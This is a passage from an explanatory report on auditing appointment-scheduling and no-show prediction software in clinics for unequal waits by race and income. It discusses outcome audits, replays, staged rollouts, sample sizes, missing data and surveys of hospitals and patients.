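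UCSF and Chicago noticed the problem before they used the software in the way that would have caused harm, so neither has figures on harm. The table also over-represents organisations where somebody looked for harm and was willing to talk about it. A clinic that had double-booked by no-show score for years without comparing patients' waits would not be in it.

### Checking the score or checking the result

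A common test for bias compares a model's accuracy between groups, but it can miss a harm that arises in the optimizer. Suppose a model predicts a 50% no-show risk for 40 of a clinic's 100 Black patients and 20 of its 100 white patients, and a 10% risk for everyone else. In each group, half of the high-risk patients and a tenth of the others miss their appointments, so the score is perfectly calibrated for both. If the clinic gives everyone with a 50% risk a shared slot, Black patients are twice as likely to get one.

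Error rates can also be hard to interpret. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* (Wang, Weiner and colleagues, 2024) tested common scores that predict which patients will return within 30 days, using 10.6 million hospital discharges in Maryland and Florida. The scores missed a larger share of the White patients who returned and wrongly flagged a larger share of the Black patients who did not.

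If a hospital gives flagged patients extra support, White patients who need it are more likely to go without. But a patient who fell ill again and could not get to a hospital also counts as a false alarm, so some of the Black patients counted this way may have needed the support. The pattern varied between hospitals. Wang and colleagues recommend such measures as a routine check but conclude that the measures cannot explain a disparity or show what to do about it.

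An outcome audit compares what people actually receive. A clinic would compare each group's days from booking to visit, minutes in the waiting room and minutes with the doctor, and would include patients who gave up and left. A hospital would compare hours of help from case managers and the days patients spend in a bed after they recover. A care home would compare the care residents got with the care they needed, and a shop would compare how much workers' pay changed from week to week. The results should be in minutes, hours or dollars as well as percentages.

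Even a thorough audit can concentrate on a model's risk scores. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) describes a two-year project at UC Davis Health, a Californian hospital system. Its model predicts hospital admissions and emergency visits so that care managers can contact the patients most at risk. In data on 114,311 people, the model underestimated risk for Black, Hispanic and Asian patients relative to white patients, and for people from disadvantaged areas relative to those from better-off areas. Staff also began calling at different times after some patients said that other demands made it hard to answer the phone. But the study's main measures were calibration and AUC, which do not show who ended up with a care manager.

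### Replaying past bookings

A clinic can check whether the software would make some groups wait longer before using it on anyone. It takes a year of past appointments and gives the model only the information available when each patient booked. The optimizer then builds a schedule for each day. An analyst uses the attendance records to work out how long each person would have waited, then averages the waits by group. The analyst can repeat this for the same patients with a different objective. Samorani and colleagues compared their objectives in a similar way.

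The analyst has to use real attendance, because a replay that draws attendance from the model's own no-show scores will not show any error in those scores. The simulator built from Middle Eastern appointments drew attendance this way.

Real attendance records are also limited because they come from the old schedule, and a patient who kept an appointment at two o'clock might have missed one at nine. A replay leaves out how people respond to the new schedule. Doctors may hurry when two patients arrive at once, clerks may move patients by hand, and patients may stop coming after a long wait. So a clinic that finds no gap in a replay still has to check for one after launch.

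### Monitoring and gradual rollout

Monitoring after launch captures these responses. A clinic also needs enough measurements from before the launch to separate the software's effect from any gap that already existed.

*Implementation of a 3-Tier Priority System for Emergency Department Patients’ Follow-up* examines who got follow-up appointments with orthopaedic surgeons at a hospital that introduced a new system for giving them to emergency patients. Black patients' odds of getting an appointment were about 0.3 times those of Hispanic patients. Insurance did not explain the difference, which remained among patients with private or military cover. But the study included only 48 Black patients, and because some groups were so small, the researchers combined patients from before and after the change. The result therefore doesn't show whether the new system widened the gap.

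Introducing software at different sites in random order gives a better comparison. Suppose 12 clinics are adopting double-booking software. In the first six, the gap in waiting time between Black patients and others grows from one minute to four. In the six that don't have the software yet, it grows from one minute to two over the same months, perhaps because of a busy winter. The software has then probably added about two minutes to the gap.

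Hartford and Brookdale both introduced their systems gradually, but not in random order, so their early sites may have differed from the later ones. Even in random order, the first six of 12 clinics could be unusual by chance. The comparison also ends when the last clinic gets the software, so it could miss patients who give up after a year of long waits.

### Complaints, incident reports and test calls

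Complaints can reveal a cost that nobody thought to measure, such as the time carers at Brookdale's Chicago home lost to slow lifts. But the number of complaints is a poor guide to how common a harm is, because residents with advanced dementia may be unable to complain and a shop worker may keep quiet for fear of losing hours. An incident form designed for falls and wrong doses may also have no place to record a forty-minute wait.

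Patients may not know that there is software to complain about. For *Artificial intelligence machine learning-driven outpatient appointment management*, Wood, Frings and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 patients at an English hospital trust that was trying AI software for appointments and reminders. Most were unaware of it, and one said, "I just thought it was exactly the same as it's always been". They were mostly satisfied, and the group was very small. But patients who have never heard of a no-show score can only report that they waited. Paige Nong, a health-policy researcher at the University of Minnesota, similarly says in Tradeoffs' *Lots of hospitals using AI, few testing for bias* (2025) that patients whose appointments are cut short may not know why.

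Researchers can also pose as patients, which requires no medical records. In *Association of Simulated Patient Race/Ethnicity With Scheduling of Primary Care Appointments* (Wisniewski and Walker, 2020), seven callers presenting as Black, Hispanic or white patients asked 804 American doctors' offices for an appointment. Offices offered the Black and Hispanic callers later dates than white callers with the same insurance, and asked them about their insurance more often. Such calls can show how clerks treat new patients, but they are less useful for testing a no-show score, because an invented patient has no missed appointments on record.

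### How many patients an audit needs

Suppose a clinic's Black patients wait 13 minutes on average and its other patients wait 10. Individual waits vary widely, with a standard deviation of 15 minutes. The number of patients the clinic needs in each group to detect this gap is

patients per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (standard deviation ÷ gap)² = 2 × 7.84 × (15 ÷ 3)² = 392

The 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5% if there is no real gap, and the 0.84 gives the clinic an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of three minutes.

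Few clinics have two groups of equal size. The next table shows what a clinic with 60 attending patients a week would need to detect the same gap.

| Minority's share of patients | Minority patients needed | Other patients needed | Weeks of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 392 | 392 | 13 |
| 30% | 280 | 653 | 16 |
| 10% | 218 | 1,960 | 36 |
| 5% | 206 | 3,920 | 69 |
| 2% | 200 | 9,800 | 167 |

A clinic with few minority patients can partly compensate by collecting data on more of its other patients, but it always needs at least 196 minority patients. If the minority is 2% of its patients, collecting the data takes more than three years, and the clinic may have changed its software by then.

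A clinic that stops early, with data on 40 minority patients and 360 others, has only about a 22% chance of detecting the three-minute gap. If the measured gap were exactly three minutes, the 95% confidence interval would range from minority patients waiting two minutes less than others to waiting eight minutes more. A manager could truthfully report no significant difference, but that would be very weak evidence that the waits were equal.

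Checking whether a repair worked takes even more data. Deleting socio-economic inputs left a 10% gap at the specialty clinic, which would be one minute here. Detecting a gap that small takes 3,528 patients in each group, nine times as many as a three-minute gap. Studying a gradual rollout also takes more patients, because the analyst has to compare two groups of patients in two sets of clinics. Detecting that software has added three minutes to a gap takes about 3,136 patients in total, four times the 784 needed to detect a three-minute gap at one clinic.

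These figures are minimums. When a session runs late, everyone after the delay waits, so 20 waits from that session contain less information than 20 from different days. Clinics can combine their records, and Gupta and colleagues advise working with other institutions when groups are small. But the combined average can hide a large gap at one clinic if several others have none.

### Missing data and missing people

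An audit by race depends on records that are often incomplete. In the simulation of New York's ventilator rule, race was missing for a third of patients, and gaps like these may be related to the harm. Suppose clerks at a clinic skip the question about race on busy days, when waits are longest. The clinic has recorded race for 60% of its Black patients, who wait 11 minutes on average, but not for the other 40%, who wait 16. The average for all its Black patients is 13 minutes. If other patients wait 10, the audit shows a gap of one minute instead of three.

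Mistakes in recorded race also tend to make a gap look smaller, because they mix the groups together. A clinic can reduce both problems by asking patients to describe themselves, and it should report how many answers are missing. Neighbourhood data, which the Toronto researchers used, can fill in for some missing answers but classifies a poor family in a rich area as rich.

An audit by race alone would also miss the poor white patients whom a race-aware objective can leave worse off. A clinic could divide its patients by race, income, language and disability together, but the groups would quickly become too small to compare, and the extra comparisons would produce more false alarms. With 20 independent comparisons at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The clinic would do better to choose a few combinations beforehand, starting with the groups that the objective might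 harm.

The hardest harm to detect is that people stop coming. Nong fears that patients who get only five minutes with a doctor may avoid going back. Their absence can make waits look shorter in an audit. Suppose a clinic has 100 Black patients. The 50 with high no-show scores wait 20 minutes and the 50 with low scores wait 8, so the average wait is 14 minutes. If 25 of the high-score patients stop coming, the average falls to 12, even though nobody's wait has become shorter.

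To find these people, a clinic could take everyone who booked in a particular month, follow them for a year, and phone a sample of those who did not come back. Some will have recovered, moved or found another doctor, so the clinic should compare the reasons people give as well as the number who did not return. This method would still miss anyone who never booked because a relative had warned them about the waits.

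### Do hospitals check their administrative models?

Scheduling is one of the fastest-growing uses of predictive software in American hospitals. ONC, the federal government's health-technology office, reports that 67% of hospitals with predictive AI used it for scheduling in 2024, up from 51% in 2023. The share of all hospitals rose from about 34% to 48%. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) puts that share at 53% in 2025, although its survey also counted software outside the hospital's electronic record system. The survey question lists no-show prediction as an example of scheduling but does not cover whether hospitals double-book.

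The best-known figures on bias testing come from the 2023 survey. McDill (2025), in *New study analyzes hospitals' use of AI-assisted predictive tools*, reports that 61% of hospitals with predictive models had evaluated them for accuracy and 44% for bias. ONC's breakdown shows that the 44% had tested all or most of their models for bias and another 29% had tested some, so most hospitals had done at least some bias testing. In 2024, 57% had tested all or most of their models, 17% had tested some or few, and 21% did not know, which leaves about 5% that had tested none.

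These answers show little about scheduling. About half of the hospitals responded in 2024, usually through one person, and ONC does not report bias testing separately for each use. A hospital could test most of its models but not the one that predicts no-shows. There is some reason to suspect this, because hospitals in the 2023 survey were less likely to evaluate models for billing and outpatient follow-up than models for clinical care (Association of Health Care Journalists, *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*, 2025).

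Nong's explanation is that hospitals have lawyers, quality teams and regulators to worry about clinical mistakes, but much less oversight of operations. Clinical models do not always get careful checks either. In a science advisory on heart and stroke care, Jain, Goto and colleagues (2025) found that bias assessment and monitoring after launch vary considerably.

A hospital that says it tests for bias may test only the model's score. *Equity and AI Governance at Academic Medical Centers* (2024) draws on interviews with 17 people who oversee data and software at 13 American academic medical centres. Four of the centres made bias or equity a priority. Most interviewees who discussed the subject saw bias as a property of the model, such as different accuracy for different racial groups.

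One interviewee described a wider review of a no-show model. The model used race and religion, but the team was more concerned about whom it would identify. "Who are the sorts of people who don't show up?" the interviewee asked, and named people who need a wheelchair or have no transport. Double-booking would put those patients in the worst slots whatever inputs the model used. The team raised this concern without the data that an outcome audit would use to investigate it. The researchers found that attention to equity generally depended on someone's personal interest, so it could disappear when that person left.

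Money is another obstacle. One academic centre had about half of a statistician's time to evaluate its models, and interviewees expected smaller hospitals to install a vendor's model without testing it. Vendors can do some of the testing, since 80% of hospitals with predictive AI get at least some of it from their electronic records vendor. But a vendor that tests a score on national data cannot tell which patients each clinic will double-book.

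Poorer hospitals are less likely to use these models but also less able to check them. In 2024, 37% of independent hospitals used predictive AI, compared with 86% of those in larger systems. Nong says that hospitals with few resources must either use tools they cannot test or go without tools that might help their patients. She suggests publicly funded technical support, similar to the regional centres that once helped small hospitals adopt electronic records.

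### What patients think

Patients seem warier of no-show prediction than of medical prediction. *How Patients Distinguish Between Clinical and Administrative Predictive Models in Health Care* (2024) reports a survey of 1,488 American adults in late 2021. Of those surveyed, 36.6% were comfortable with a model that predicts missed appointments, compared with 55.8% for one that diagnoses a stroke in an emergency. The fewest, 21.6%, were comfortable with a model that predicts whether patients will pay their bills.

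Other surveys appear to show the opposite. In *Public perceptions of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Witkowski, Dougherty and Neely, 2024), 84.2% of 600 Florida adults were comfortable with AI that schedules appointments and follow-ups, a higher share than for any medical task surveyed. *Listening to Patients' Voices on the Use of AI in Health Care* also reports greater comfort with AI for nonclinical purposes such as improving workflows.

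Much of the difference between 36.6% and 84.2% may come from how the researchers counted. The Florida figure of 84.2% includes people who were "somewhat comfortable", and only 40.7% were very comfortable. The national survey also offered "somewhat comfortable" as an answer, but its figure excludes people who chose it.

The surveys also asked different questions. Someone may be happy for a computer to find her an open slot but dislike it predicting that she probably won't come. Neither survey asked how people would feel about having to share a slot, or being offered a free ride, because of such a prediction.

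In the national survey, people who had experienced discrimination in health care had about half the odds of being comfortable with both administrative models, after adjustment for race, income and other characteristics. People who said their health system's privacy policies were clear were more comfortable. The survey cannot show what caused these differences. Earlier research found that patients who have faced discrimination are more likely to withhold information from their doctors, which leaves hospitals with poorer data and can make predictions for these patients less accurate.
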